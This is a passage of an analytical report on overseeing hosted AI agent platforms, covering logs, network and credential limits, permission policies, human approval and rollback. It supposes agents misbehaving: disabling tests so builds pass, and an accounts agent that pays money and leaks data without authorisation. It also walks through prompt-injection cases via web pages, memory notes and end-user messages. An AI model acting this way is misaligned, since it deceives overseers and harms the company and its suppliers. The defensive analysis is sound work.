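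How long Anthropic keeps these requests depends on the model. It requires 30 days of data retention for its Covered Models, which in late 2026 were Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. According to *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*, an Anthropic help page for customers that handle health data, the rule is part of the company's safety work and applies on every platform that offers the models. The reason is presumably that some misuse, such as an attack split into harmless-looking steps, only becomes visible across many requests. A provider can't look for such a pattern in requests it has already discarded.

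Suppose the company runs its build agent on the self-hosted service with Claude Fable 5.2 and sends the requests to the Claude API. The company's own database holds the official history, but Anthropic retains the requests for 30 days. Because each request repeats much of what came before, the retained requests probably add up to most of the same transcript. Self-hosting would therefore not give the company the only copy.

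The company could avoid the 30-day retention rule by choosing a model that is not on the list. If it has a zero-data-retention contract with Anthropic, it can also allow 30-day retention in one workspace and keep the contract's terms in the others, so the exception would cover only the build agent. The rule still applies on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, but the retained data stays in the cloud company's environment. Anthropic may be loosening the rule. On 23 November 2026 it announced a beta that combines zero data retention with what it calls Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

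According to both Vonk and KIberblick, the self-hosted service also sends Anthropic three identifiers with every request to the Claude API, one each for the session, the agent and the environment, and no setting removes them. Vonk adds that the identifiers contain no names or content, though they do encode when the customer's server created them, and that Anthropic can use them to attribute usage. The server does not send them to other providers. Both articles attribute these details to Anthropic's documentation. Neither reports a test of the actual traffic, and Vonk says he has not run the beta. Their agreement makes a misreading of the documentation unlikely, but it doesn't independently confirm what the server sends.

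The identifiers would reveal more combined than separately. Anthropic could count the company's sessions, group the requests for one repair, and see that a particular agent works mostly between midnight and 4 a.m. This is hardly sensitive for a software company, but a bank might mind more if its fraud agent ran a burst of sessions during an attack the bank had not yet disclosed.

### The case for identifiers and logs

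Researchers argued for records of this kind before the current platforms existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann et al., 2024) raises the concern that nobody has good information about where agents are used, by whom and for what. It assesses three remedies: identifiers that show an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that let others investigate afterwards. A shop could use an identifier to learn that an agent placed an order, and perhaps whom to contact if the order looks wrong.

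The identifiers in Anthropic's self-hosted service inform Anthropic, whereas Chan and colleagues mainly wanted identifiers to inform the people and businesses that deal with an agent. When a hosted agent calls an outside tool, the tool's operator learns rather little. *How an Anthropic-managed agent authenticates to your MCP server*, a guide from Zuplo, which sells software for managing such connections, describes a request that comes from one of Anthropic's published internet addresses and carries a credential. It does not mention a session identifier.

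Chan and colleagues also took seriously the objections that their proposals could harm privacy and concentrate power. A log detailed enough to explain an accident is also detailed enough to expose what a user was doing. If visibility depends on records held by a few large developers, those developers learn about everyone else's business, and rules that require such records could favour firms big enough to keep them. Users who dislike being watched might also run agents on their own machines, where developers can't monitor them. For those cases, Chan and colleagues considered whether companies that supply computing power or tools could provide some visibility instead.

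Much of this concern is justified for hosted platforms. Session logs help the engineer understand why a test was disabled, but they also put many companies' source code and internal messages on one provider's servers. Self-hosting reduces this concentration, but it makes agents less visible to the provider, which may be best placed to notice the same fault affecting customers in different industries.

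### The log as evidence

An engineer looking for a bug can usually trust the provider's log. But if the company blames the provider, for example because it believes the harness repeated a payment, the provider has an interest in what the log shows, and it also wrote and stores the log. The published material contains no evidence that a provider has falsified a log, though it is unclear how an outsider could tell if one had.

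Anthropic calls the session an "append-only" log, meaning that the software adds new events without rewriting old ones, and claims that a customer can reconstruct a whole run from it. This protects against accidental damage and against an agent in the sandbox that tries to hide what it did, because it can't reach the log from there. It protects less against the provider's own staff, because whoever runs a database can normally change its contents.

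Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry would change every later hash. If the provider sends the customer the newest hash every hour, the customer can detect any later change to the entries it covers. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guide to inspecting sessions mentions such a feature.

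A simpler method is to export events to the customer's monitoring system as they happen. The provider then can't quietly remove an event that the customer has already received. But neither exporting nor hashing reveals an event that the harness failed to log, because the provider's software produces both the stored log and the exported copy.

The customer can also delete a session on the hosted platform, and may be tempted to if its agent has just sent a client's data to the wrong address. Under the self-hosted service, the customer's administrators run the database and could alter it too. Vonk notes that the server never removes a session because of its age, so each organisation has to set its own retention period. A client or a court would have little reason to trust the self-hosted log more than a provider's. Self-hosting makes the evidence more independent in a dispute with the provider,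 but less so in a dispute with the customer's own clients.

### Recording at the customer's boundary

A customer does not have to rely on the provider's log alone, because much of what an agent does reaches systems that keep their own records. When the build agent opens a pull request, the repository's host records the time, the account and the content. If the provider did not build those systems and can't edit their records, a match between the two accounts is good evidence that both are right, and a mismatch is informative too:

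| Provider's event log | Record at the repository's host | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One call | One request | The agent acted as logged |
| One call | No request | The request failed on the way or went somewhere else |
| No call | One request | The log is incomplete, or someone else used the credential |
| One call | Two requests | The harness or a network program repeated the request |

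The last row would help settle the dispute over a repeated payment, because the payment service's record would show two requests even if the log contained only one.

The comparison only works if the customer can tell its agent's requests from other traffic. The address range that Zuplo gives for Anthropic's hosted traffic contains 2,048 addresses, and requests from the connectors in Anthropic's chat product come from the same range. An address therefore shows that a request came through Anthropic, but not which agent sent it or whether an agent sent it at all. The customer should give the build agent a credential that nobody else uses. It also has to enter the server's address correctly. If the stored credential doesn't match that address, the platform tries to connect without one, and the customer's record will show an anonymous request.

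How much a boundary record covers depends on where the sandbox is. On the fully hosted version, the customer sees only the requests that reach its own systems, not the commands run in Anthropic's container or any traffic to other companies. With a self-hosted sandbox, the customer's machine runs the commands, so its security software can record each program that starts and each connection it opens. Anthropic and The Decoder both say that the customer's audit logging applies there. Such a record would show the 40 packages that appeared in the event log only as "done".

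These records need protection from the agent. KIberblick reports a warning in Anthropic's documentation that, in the self-hosted service, the agent's command line has all the rights of the worker program that runs it. If the worker can write to the machine's log files, the agent can alter them by mistake or because an attacker has planted an instruction. The obvious precaution is to send each record to another machine as soon as it appears.

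The strongest objection to evidence held by the provider is that nobody else can check what the agent did. Boundary records, such as firewall logs, make that check possible, but they answer only half of the engineer's question. A firewall can show that the agent contacted the package registry at 2:20 a.m. Only the provider's log, or a gateway that saves each request to the model, can show what the model had read before it decided to do so.

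### What developers disclose to everyone else

People outside the customer's organisation have none of these records and depend on what developers publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with the developers. Twelve were chat applications with agentic tools, five worked in a web browser and thirteen automated business processes.

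For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by third parties. Developers of the more autonomous agents were only slightly more open. Of the 13 agents the researchers rated most autonomous, four came with a safety evaluation of the agent's behaviour rather than the model's. For many of the business agents, the researchers could not tell from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs.

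The index describes agents as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon opened their hosted platforms, so its counts don't apply directly to those services. Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation is better than the index's average on the last point, since both explain in detail how a customer can inspect a session. But session logs can't provide everything the index measures. A customer's log shows what one agent did in one company, while a prospective buyer or a regulator would want to know how often agents on the platform disable tests, leak passwords or pay invoices twice. The providers hold transcripts that could be used to estimate those rates, but the customers own the data and would have to agree to its use.

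## Who can limit or stop an action before it happens?

The customer chooses most of the limits on a hosted agent, and the provider's software enforces most of them. Some limits apply for a whole session: which tools the agent has, which sites its sandbox can reach and which credentials it can use. Permission policies and human approval apply to individual tool calls. If none of these prevents an unwanted action, someone who notices in time can still interrupt the run.

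### Switching tools off

The simplest way to prevent an action is not to give the agent a tool for it. Anthropic's *Tools* lists a standard set of eight: one for running commands, five for reading, writing, editing or searching files, and two for searching the web and fetching pages. All eight are on by default, but the customer can turn some off, or start with everything off and enable only a few. If the model calls a tool that isn't enabled, the server rejects the call without checking any permission policy.

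However, the command-line tool, bash, can do most of what the other seven tools do. An agent can use it to rewrite a file without the editing tool, or to download a page without the web tools if the network allows it. Turning off the two web tools therefore isn't enough to keep the build agent off the web. The company would also have to restrict the network or remove bash, which a build agent can hardly do without.

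The customer can choose which of an MCP server's tools the agent may use. An example from OpenAI connects an agent to GitHub but lists only the tools for searching and reading issues, so the agent can't open or close issues through that connection. According to OpenAI's *Agents*, a customer that supplies no list allows every tool on the server. This presumably includes tools the server's owner adds later, so a harmless connection might later allow deletions.

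### Restricting the network

Anthropic's hosted sandbox has two network modes. In the limited mode, the sandbox can reach only the hosts the customer lists, and with an empty list it can reach none. In the unrestricted mode, it can reach any host on the internet except those on a general safety blocklist, which Anthropic controls. Anthropic recommends the limited mode unless the agent has to reach sites the customer can't name in advance.

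In May 2026, agents had unrestricted network access by default, according to Anthropic's guide from that month. Commands also run without approval by default. If a customer changed neither setting, its agent could submit forms, post data or create accounts on other people's sites without anyone's approval. Anthropic warns that the model's own behaviour can't replace a network rule, because an agent may try another way after a site blocks its request.

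A network list still has some gaps. The build agent needs to download libraries, and Anthropic offers a single switch for this. The switch opens 36 hosts, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket as well as the package registries, and Anthropic can change the list. Anybody can open an account on those code hosts, so the switch also opens places where an agent could publish the company's code. A company that needs only Python packages would do better to list the two Python hosts itself. (It then has to install the packages during the session, because Anthropic rejects a preinstalled package list unless the switch is on.)

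A list of allowed hosts limits where an agent can send data, but not what data it sends. Anthropic says that when customers run their own proxy, the agent can send data to any domain the proxy allows. If the build agent is allowed to contact the ticketing system, it can paste a password into a ticket.

The two web tools run on Anthropic's servers, outside the sandbox. In May, the network list didn't apply to them, so an agent confined to one host could still fetch pages from others. In the later edition of the guide, the list applies to both tools on the hosted version, but still not with a self-hosted sandbox. If a bank runs the sandbox behind its own firewall, the firewall can't block these tools' requests because the pages are fetched by Anthropic's servers. To limit those requests, the bank has to restrict the domains in the tools' own settings or turn the tools off.

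Pluto Security, a security vendor, tested the hosted network controls and reported that they worked. It also noted that the sandbox must connect to Anthropic's own infrastructure, so the customer's list does not cover everything the sandbox can contact.

According to OpenAI, its hosted sandbox allows outbound network access by default, but a customer can block it entirely or list the permitted hosts. If a permitted site redirects to another address, both addresses must be on the list. Customers can also save network settings in a template, and a session that uses the template can't broaden them. A security team could therefore set the network limits once and let developers adjust everything else, as long as the developers use the template.

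### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

An agent can do little on an outside service without a credential. Anthropic's first design left credentials within reach of the code the model wrote. Anthropic was particularly concerned that someone who stole them could, for example, start new sessions without the original restrictions and assign work to those sessions.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep the credentials in vaults. Suppose the build agent needs a key to update the company's ticketing system from the command line. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes an arrangement that works like this:

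1. The company stores the key in a vault and names the ticketing system as the only host that may receive it.
2. The platform puts a placeholder, a meaningless string of characters, in the sandbox where a program would normally look for the key.
3. The agent runs a command that sends a request to the ticketing system and includes the placeholder.
4. A proxy outside the sandbox checks the destination, replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.
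5. If the agent sends the placeholder to any other host, the proxy leaves it as it is, and the recipient gets a useless string.

If an attacker's hidden instruction leads the agent to post the key on a website, the attacker gets only the placeholder, because the agent never had the real key.

This arrangement prevents theft of the key but not misuse of it. The proxy checks a request's destination but not whether the request is wise, so if the key allows deleting tickets and the agent asks the ticketing system to delete 400 of them, the proxy still attaches the key. The company can reduce this risk by issuing a key that can create and edit tickets but not delete them. Anthropic calls narrow keys an obvious precaution but didn't want to depend on them alone, since that would mean assuming that the model can't do much harm with limited access, and models keep getting more capable.

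The company also needs to consider the different routes an agent can use to make a change. For the build agent, Anthropic uses the repository's token to copy the code when a session starts, and sets up the connection so that the agent can push changes from the command line without handling the token. An approval rule on the MCP tool that opens pull requests doesn't cover those pushes. To be sure that no code reaches the main branch without review, the company should set a review requirement at the repository's host, where it applies whichever route the agent uses.

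The placeholder system also has documented gaps. Some programs use a key to get a second, temporary token, and the proxy doesn't hide that second token. Programs that use the key to compute a signature inside the sandbox don't work, because they compute it from the placeholder instead of the real key.

The customer can also choose which part of a request may contain the key. Most services expect it in the header, which identifies the sender, but by default Anthropic's proxy also replaces the placeholder in the body, which contains the content. If the placeholder ended up in the text of a ticket, the proxy would insert the key there, and everyone who could read the ticket could read the key. Anthropic recommends allowing only the header where the service permits it.

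Withdrawing a credential can stop a running agent. Anthropic rechecks the vault at intervals during a session, so deleting or replacing a credential takes effect without a restart. But OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential doesn't stop a running session, and that a sandbox keeps using the old key until the customer creates a new session. In an emergency, the surest method on either platform is probably to cancel the key with the service that issued it, because every copy then stops working.

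A customer with a self-hosted sandbox can run its own proxy or use one from the sandbox's supplier. Cloudflare (2026), for example, lets customers set outbound rules for each agent or each of their own clients, and add their own code to the proxy. That code could refuse deletion requests, which customers can't do by choosing allowed hosts on Anthropic's platform. OpenAI's placeholder system works only with OpenAI-hosted sandboxes, so customers who host their own need another method.

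### Permission policies and the denial that a customer can't override

Credentials and network rules treat every call in a session alike. A permission policy can distinguish between one call and the next. Anthropic's *Permission policies* describes three, which a customer can assign to a whole set of tools or to a single tool:

| Policy | What happens when the model calls the tool | Default for |
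|---|---|---|
| `always_allow` | The call runs | Built-in tools |
| `always_ask` | The session pauses until the customer allows or denies the call | MCP tools |
| `auto` | Anthropic's server allows the call, denies it or refers it to the customer | Nothing |

The defaults rely on the sandbox to contain harm. The build agent can freely edit and delete its copy of the code, but it needs approval before it uses an outside system through MCP. The same rule covers any tool that a server's owner adds later. But a sandbox with open network access doesn't reliably contain harm, because a bash command run inside it can change outside systems as easily as an MCP tool can.

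Under `auto`, the server considers the tool, its input, the agent's earlier calls and what the customer has asked for, so it can treat two calls to the same tool differently. In Anthropic's example, the agent calls bash with `rm -rf /workspace/reports`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The server classifies the call as high-risk and denies it before it runs. The model receives an error message that it doesn't have permission to use bash, and the event log records the denial with the reason code `high_risk`.

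The customer can't reverse a denial that Anthropic's server makes under `auto`, even though the decision is about the customer's own files. If the customer's software sends an approval for the denied call, the server rejects it as an invalid request. When the server can't reach a conclusion about a call, it refers the call to the customer, who can approve or deny it as usual.

The customer has a good deal of control over whether the server makes such decisions. No tool uses `auto` unless the customer selects it. A company that wants to approve deletions itself can put bash under `always_ask` and leave other tools under `auto`. It can also post a message telling the agent to delete the old reports, and the server may then allow a new call it would otherwise have denied. This doesn't always work, because the server treats some calls as high-risk no matter who asks for them.

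The session continues after a denial, so the model may try another way to do the same thing, such as moving the folder or overwriting the files one by one. The server would evaluate each of these calls too, with the earlier ones as context. The reason code on a denial identifies only the category, not the rule behind it.

A customer can change an agent's policies at any time, but running sessions keep the tool settings they started with. If an engineer notices that the build agent is deleting things and changes bash to `always_ask`, the change applies only to new sessions, so she has to interrupt the current one to stop it.

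Permission policies don't apply to custom tools, because the customer's software controls whether they run. A payment tool could reject any amount over $500, check the supplier against an approved list, or wait for two signatures. Anthropic can't override a rejection, because the customer's software makes the payment. But the customer has to write and maintain these checks, and if it writes none, the only limits are whatever the payment service imposes.

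### When an end user's words count as the customer's

The server's judgement under `auto` depends partly on what the customer wants, which it infers from the customer's messages to the session. It ignores anything resembling an instruction in a web page, tool result, MCP server response or message from another of the session's agents. This is a sensible defence against planted instructions. The text "the user wants you to delete the reports" on a web page may mislead the model, but the server doesn't treat it as permission.

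The defence depends on the customer writing the messages, but many customers build services in which someone else writes them. Suppose a shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds, and its website passes each shopper's text to the session as a message. A shopper writes that the manager has agreed to a $900 refund. The server receives this in the same form as an instruction from the shop, so it may treat the message as the shop's intent and allow a refund it would otherwise have stopped.

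Anthropic documents this weakness and advises customers to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let the end user run without review. The shop would therefore put refunds under `always_ask` and send the approval requests to its staff. If the website let the shopper confirm the request instead, the approval wouldn't provide any protection.

The shop could also make refunds a custom tool, so that its own program looks up the order and checks what the customer is owed before paying. This is probably better for a busy shop, since the amount owed is recorded in its database and doesn't depend on how persuasive the customer is. Staff would then need to review only the cases the program couldn't settle.

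### How much protection does human approval give?

Under `always_ask`, the session pauses and sends the customer's software the name of the tool and its input. Somebody then allows or denies the call, and can attach an explanation to a denial, such as an instruction to use the test system instead. The model receives the explanation and continues. The session usually waits until it gets an answer, so an approval request at 1 a.m. may delay the build agent's overnight run until somebody arrives at work.

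Anthropic's platform can't detect whether a person made the decision to approve an action. It receives the approval from the customer's software, and the message is the same whether an engineer investigated the action or a program approves everything automatically. The customer can also send several approvals in a single request, which makes it easy to approve a queue of actions without reading it. The log shows an auditor that the customer's software sent the approvals, but the auditor would need the customer's own records to find out who reviewed what.

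An approval request may not give even a careful reviewer enough information to judge whether an action is safe. In one of Anthropic's examples, the call awaiting approval is a command to install the packages listed in a file called `requirements.txt`. The request includes the command but not the list, so the reviewer has to open the file and check it for suspicious packages. Most people will do this the first time, but only some will still do it the fiftieth time.

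The obvious statistic, the share of requests that people approve, is a poor measure of how well they review them. The following figures are invented. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which ten would do harm, and each of two reviewers rejects 50:

| | Reviewer who rejects at random | Reviewer who reads each request |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful requests rejected | 0.5 on average | 9 |
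| Harmless requests rejected | 49.5 on average | 41 |

Both reviewers approve 95% of requests, but one of them is about 18 times better at stopping harm. A high approval rate might mean that people have stopped reading the requests, or that the agent mostly asks for reasonable things. To tell which, a customer needs to know how many of the harmful requests its reviewers reject. It could measure this by occasionally inserting test requests that its staff should refuse, with safeguards so that nothing happens if they approve one.

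The automated check under `auto` needs the same test. Suppose the server denies nine of the ten harmful calls in the same 1,000 and wrongly denies 1% of the other 990. About ten of its denials would be mistaken, which is more than half, even though it judged about 99% of the calls correctly. Because harmful calls are rare, even a small error rate among harmless ones blocks many of them, and the customer can't override any of these denials.

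Anthropic's guide to the policies doesn't say how often `auto` denies safe calls or allows harmful ones. Rates for Claude Code would be only a rough guide, because it is a different product. A developer watching an agent edit her own project knows more about each request than a clerk answering a queue of requests from a dozen agents. A customer can get some evidence from its own logs, since the platform records each verdict. Mistaken denials are fairly easy to count, because somebody usually complains about them. To find harmful calls that the server allowed, the customer has to read a sample of the calls that nobody complained about.

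Approval also takes time. If a repair involves 120 commands and an engineer spends 30 seconds on each, she spends an hour supervising work she might have done herself. It makes more sense to let the agent work freely on its copy of the code, with restricted network access, and require approval only for the few calls that reach other people. The engineer then reviews one pull request, which she has more reason to read carefully than each of the 120 commands.

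### Interrupting a run

A customer can also stop an agent that is already working. On Anthropic's platform, the customer sends an interrupt event. If several agents are working in parallel in the session, Anthropic says the interrupt stops all of them unless the customer names one. With OpenAI's Agents API, the customer can cancel the current turn, and the session and its earlier work remain available. The customer can also send a new message to redirect the agent without stopping it.

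OpenAI warns that closing the event stream doesn't cancel the task. An engineer who tries to stop the agent by shutting her laptop leaves it running on OpenAI's servers, because she has to send an explicit cancellation request.

Interruption is most useful for work that goes wrong slowly. If the build agent misunderstands the problem and starts a three-hour rewrite of the wrong module, an engineer who checks after ten minutes can save most of that time. Interruption is much less useful against a single harmful call. A payment request may take less than a second, and an interrupt can't recall it once it has reached the payment service, so the limit on such calls has to be in place beforehand.

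### How OpenAI, Google and Amazon compare

OpenAI's Agents API has close equivalents to Anthropic's limits on tools, networks and credentials, but its documentation describes no comparable pause before an MCP call. According to OpenAI's *MCP connections*, the service calls the MCP server and returns the result to the agent, so the customer's application doesn't need to handle each call. An MCP connection's settings include a list of permitted tools but no approval setting. OpenAI gives two reasons a session waits for the customer: the agent has called one of the customer's own functions, or the customer has to connect an environment.

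| Limit | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| MCP tools the agent may call | Chosen by the customer | Chosen by the customer; all tools if it supplies no list |
| Sandbox network | Limited or unrestricted | Open by default; restricted or blocked on request |
| Credentials | Vault and proxy | Vault and proxy, for OpenAI-hosted sandboxes and MCP connections that OpenAI makes |
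| Approval before an MCP call | On by default | No setting in the MCP guide |
| Provider's verdict on each call | Optional, and final if it is a denial | None described in the MCP guide |
| Customer's own functions | Customer's software decides | Customer's software decides |

OpenAI offers approval in products that leave more of the agent loop with the customer. OpenAI says developers using its Responses API can let MCP calls run automatically or require explicit approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* places approvals in the harness, which the customer runs when using the Agents SDK. The SDK can pause for a person's decision, and for some tools the customer's code can approve or reject a call immediately. A customer that moves from the SDK to the hosted API may therefore have to rebuild this approval step.

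On OpenAI's platform, a customer can require approval for an action by making it a function. For example, instead of connecting its build agent to an MCP tool that merges code, the customer writes a function called "merge", and the session waits while the customer's application asks an engineer. According to OpenAI's *Functions*, the customer's code runs the function and returns either a result or an error, so it can return an error if the engineer refuses. OpenAI evidently expects customers to want this, since it publishes a sample agent for handling outages that requests approval before recovery actions. But the customer has to recognise which actions need a function, whereas Anthropic's platform holds every MCP call by default.

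OpenAI controls the agent's base instructions, and the customer's instructions are added after them. The customer can add "never merge without approval", but the settings offer no way to remove OpenAI's instructions. Instructions influence what the model tries to do, while Anthropic's `auto` policy blocks a call after the model has made it. Instructions are the weaker limit because a model can fail to follow them.

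Each agent on Frontier can have its own identity, and TechInformed reported OpenAI's claim that companies can limit its access "to exactly what each task requires". To set those limits, somebody at the company has to work out what each task requires, which is simple for the build agent and much harder for an agent that answers whatever the sales team asks.

Amazon's plan to give every agent and subagent its own verifiable identity would help in a similar way. If a subagent that only reads logs has its own credentials, AWS or another service can refuse its request to change a database while accepting the same request from a subagent with that job. The identity doesn't limit anything until somebody writes such a rule. Google's platform has supported customers' own functions since July, so a customer there could presumably add its own checks, as with OpenAI. It is unconfirmed whether Google's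 service or Amazon's joint service with OpenAI can pause an individual tool call for approval, or whether either company makes a judgement on calls that the customer can't override. A customer choosing between the platforms should test this with a harmless call before relying on it, for example by telling the agent to delete an empty folder and checking who can refuse the call.

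## What can be undone after a hosted agent has acted?

If no limit stops a harmful action, the customer has to repair the damage, and how much it can repair depends mostly on where the damage is. A customer can restore much of what an agent changes on the platform, but no platform can take back an email that somebody has read.

The word "rollback" hides this difference, because people use it for four separate operations:

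- Restoring the sandbox returns the agent's files to an earlier state.
- Returning to an earlier configuration gives new sessions the agent's old instructions, model and tools.
- Correcting memory removes or replaces a note that later sessions would read.
- Reversing an outside effect changes something back in a system that the platform doesn't run, such as a bank account.

None of these substitutes for another. If the build agent disables a test because of a bad note, restoring its files leaves the note in place, and the agent may disable the test again in its next session. The table shows who can do each on Anthropic's platform.

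| To undo | Fully hosted | Self-hosted sandbox | Self-hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to sandbox files | Anthropic saves the latest state; the customer keeps any earlier copies | Customer, or its sandbox company | Customer |
| A change of configuration | Customer, using versions that Anthropic stores | Customer, using versions that Anthropic stores | Customer (probable) |
| A bad note in memory | Customer, using versions that Anthropic stores | Customer, using versions that Anthropic stores | Customer (probable) |
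| An outside effect | Whoever runs the outside system | Whoever runs the outside system | Whoever runs the outside system |

### Restoring the sandbox

Anthropic saves a copy of the sandbox when a session goes idle. This copy helps after an interruption, but if it was saved after a mistake, it includes the mistake. Anthropic's guides to starting and managing sessions don't describe a command for restoring an earlier copy. The engineer can get much the same result with Git, the version-control program that tracks the company's code. If the agent commits its work after each successful step, she can return the code to any of those commits.

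Saved files may also expire. According to *Claude Managed Agents Sessions*, a third party's notes on the platform, Anthropic keeps a sandbox's files and packages for 30 days after creating the sandbox, even if the session stays active. A session resumed after that starts with a fresh sandbox. Anthropic's two session guides don't give this figure, so a customer with month-long sessions may want to confirm it with Anthropic.

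OpenAI may delete a hosted sandbox after an hour with no activity or keep-alive signals. However, at the end of each turn it publishes copies of the files in the sandbox's outputs folder. OpenAI's *Files and artifacts* says the customer can still download these copies after the sandbox is deleted. They preserve finished work, but not the rest of the agent's workspace.

Customers who host their own sandboxes have to arrange restoration themselves. OpenAI's *Sandbox lifecycle* warns that giving a replacement machine the old environment's identifier doesn't bring back the old files, so the customer needs separate storage or snapshots. Some sandbox companies provide this. According to Anthropic, Daytona can pause a sandbox and restore it with its full state. A customer that takes a snapshot before every risky step may get better restoration than the fully hosted version provides.

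Deleting a session is a poor way to undo what the agent did. Anthropic's *Session operations* explains that deletion permanently removes the session's record, events, sandbox and the files it produced, but not memory stores. The build agent's pull request would also remain in the repository, so the engineer would lose her record of what the agent did without reversing most of its effects. On OpenAI's platform, deleting a session with a self-hosted sandbox doesn't stop the machine, which the customer has to shut down separately.

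### Returning to an earlier configuration

Suppose the team adds a line to the build agent's instructions on Monday, telling it to get builds passing as fast as possible, and by Wednesday the agent is disabling tests. On Anthropic's platform, each change to an agent's configuration creates a numbered version, and Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes how to list these versions. New sessions use the latest version unless the customer names another, so the team can start Wednesday night's session with the version from before Monday's change. Anthropic's *Start a session* also suggests using version numbers to introduce a change gradually, which would have let the team try the new line on a few builds first.

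A session already in progress keeps the model, instructions and skills it started with, but the engineer can replace its tools and permission policies for that session alone. She can do this once she has interrupted the session, it is idle, and no background workflow is still open. She could then require approval for the command-line tool and let the agent carry on without losing the night's work.

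Some companies use a coordinating agent that delegates jobs to other agents. The coordinator's version of each subordinate agent changes only when someone updates the coordinator. If it picked up a faulty version, it will keep using that version until the team updates the coordinator, even if they have already fixed the subordinate agent. The provider can also revise the harness even when the team has specified an old version of an agent.

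OpenAI lets customers save, update and delete reusable agents, but whether it keeps earlier versions is unconfirmed. Customers can keep those versions themselves by storing each configuration in their own repository. On any platform, restoring an old configuration changes only what the agent does next, so someone still has to re-enable any tests the agent disabled.

### How one note affects later runs

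According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a memory store appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox. The agent reads and edits the notes there with its ordinary file tools, and it can write to the store by default. Several sessions can share a store.

Suppose the build agent visits a web page about a library, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to record that this project downloads its packages from a certain address. The agent saves the note. The next night's session starts with an empty context and never opens the page, but it finds the address among the team's other conventions and uses it. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Using agent memory* warns that later sessions read the planted text as trusted memory.

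An honest mistake can spread in the same way. If nobody updates the build agent's note about version 4 after the team moves to version 5, the agent may try to reinstall version 3 in each of its next 20 repairs. Deleting the note helps with later repairs, but somebody still has to review the 20 pull requests the agent has already opened.

Read-only access is the safest setting because the sandbox rejects any attempt to change the memory store. It suits company standards and other reference material, but it can't protect notes that the agent is supposed to write for itself, which are the reason many customers want memory. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors in a testimonial in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. The announcement doesn't explain how Rakuten measured this, but even a much smaller gain would be a reason to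 accept some risk.

### Correcting a note

Every change to a note creates a new version, and the customer can read the earlier ones. To remove the attacker's address, the engineer would proceed as follows:

1. She lists the note's versions and finds the one that added the address. According to Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*, each version records whether the change came from a session, a person, a program's own account or an API key.
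2. If a session made the change, she opens its transcript to see what the agent had been reading. If somebody has deleted the session, its identifier remains but the transcript doesn't.
3. She copies the text of the last good version and writes it back as a new one, because the platform has no restore command. She can make this conditional on the note being unchanged since she read it, so that she doesn't overwrite another session's edit.
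4. If the bad version contained a password or personal data, she redacts it. This removes the text but keeps the record of who made the change and when. The platform doesn't allow redaction of the current version, so she has to replace it first.

Anthropic keeps each version of a note for 30 days. It keeps the recent versions of an existing note even after that, but does not specify how many count as recent. A note that the agent edits every night could therefore lose its last good version before anyone notices a problem. Customers who need a longer history can export it. Deleting a store also deletes its notes and their history.

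The announcement of the memory feature said customers could roll back to an earlier version. They can do this for a single note, but the guide describes no way to restore a whole memory store to its state on a given date. If an agent has damaged 200 notes, the customer needs a program to find and rewrite each one.

The correction may also come too late for sessions that are already running. The platform copies the corrected note to every session that shares the store, but a model that read the old text earlier may still have it in context. The customer can't detach a store from a running session, so it is safer to stop the session and start another. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Google or Amazon offers a comparable history of an agent's memory.

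### Dreaming

A memory store accumulates duplicate, contradictory and outdated notes over many sessions. Anthropic's scheduled dreaming process, still a research preview, is meant to clean them up. Anthropic said in its May 2026 launch post that dreaming could update memory automatically or let the customer review the changes first.

Anthropic's developer guide, *Dreams*, describes a more cautious mechanism that leaves the original memory store unchanged. A dream takes one memory store and transcripts of one to 100 sessions. It copies the store, then has a Claude model merge duplicates in the copy, replace outdated notes and add patterns it finds in the transcripts. The customer can inspect the new store and either attach it to future sessions or delete it. "Automatic" updating would presumably mean that the customer's sessions switch to the new store without review.

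This makes a dream easy to undo as long as the original store exists, because the customer can attach it again. Any notes the agent has since written to the new store won't be in the original, so somebody has to copy over the ones worth keeping. When a store is filling up, Anthropic advises running a dream, switching to the result, and then archiving or deleting the original. A customer that deletes the original right away loses the simplest way to undo the dream. Archiving is also permanent, and new sessions can't use an archived store.

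A dream might correct the attacker's note, for example if the transcripts show downloads from that address failing. But it might also reinforce the note. If 20 sessions have followed it, their transcripts all show the agent downloading packages from the same address, which looks like an established convention. The dream could turn the note into a more general rule and remove the original wording that would have made an engineer suspicious. This is an inference from the design, not a reported incident.

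Anthropic's guide doesn't include how often dreams introduce errors. Harvey, which makes software for law firms, reported that its completion rate rose about sixfold with dreaming in its own tests, but that rate doesn't measure how many of the new notes were wrong. Customers can watch a dream as it runs and read its transcript afterwards. Since a store can hold 10,000 notes, it would be better for a reviewer to compare the two stores automatically and read only the differences, starting with those about web addresses, credentials or permissions.

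### Five actions and their remedies

An agent's outside effects are harder to deal with. Suppose a company's accounts agent notices that the payment program deducts 5% from everything it pays one supplier. It concludes that this is a bug and does five things overnight:

1. It edits a file in its sandbox to remove the discount.
2. It pushes the edit to the company's shared repository as a commit.
3. It changes a row in the company's ledger, raising the year's total for the supplier from $9,500 to $10,000.
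4. It emails the supplier an apology, with a spreadsheet showing every supplier's discount.
5. It pays the supplier the "missing" $500.

In the morning, an accountant points out that the supplier had agreed to the discount. The company now has to deal with five mistakes:

| Action | Best remedy | Classification | If the session resumes from its log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file | Restore the old text | Reversible | The saved file still contains the edit |
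| Pushed commit | Push a second commit that cancels it | Reversible until somebody uses the code | The repository still has the commit |
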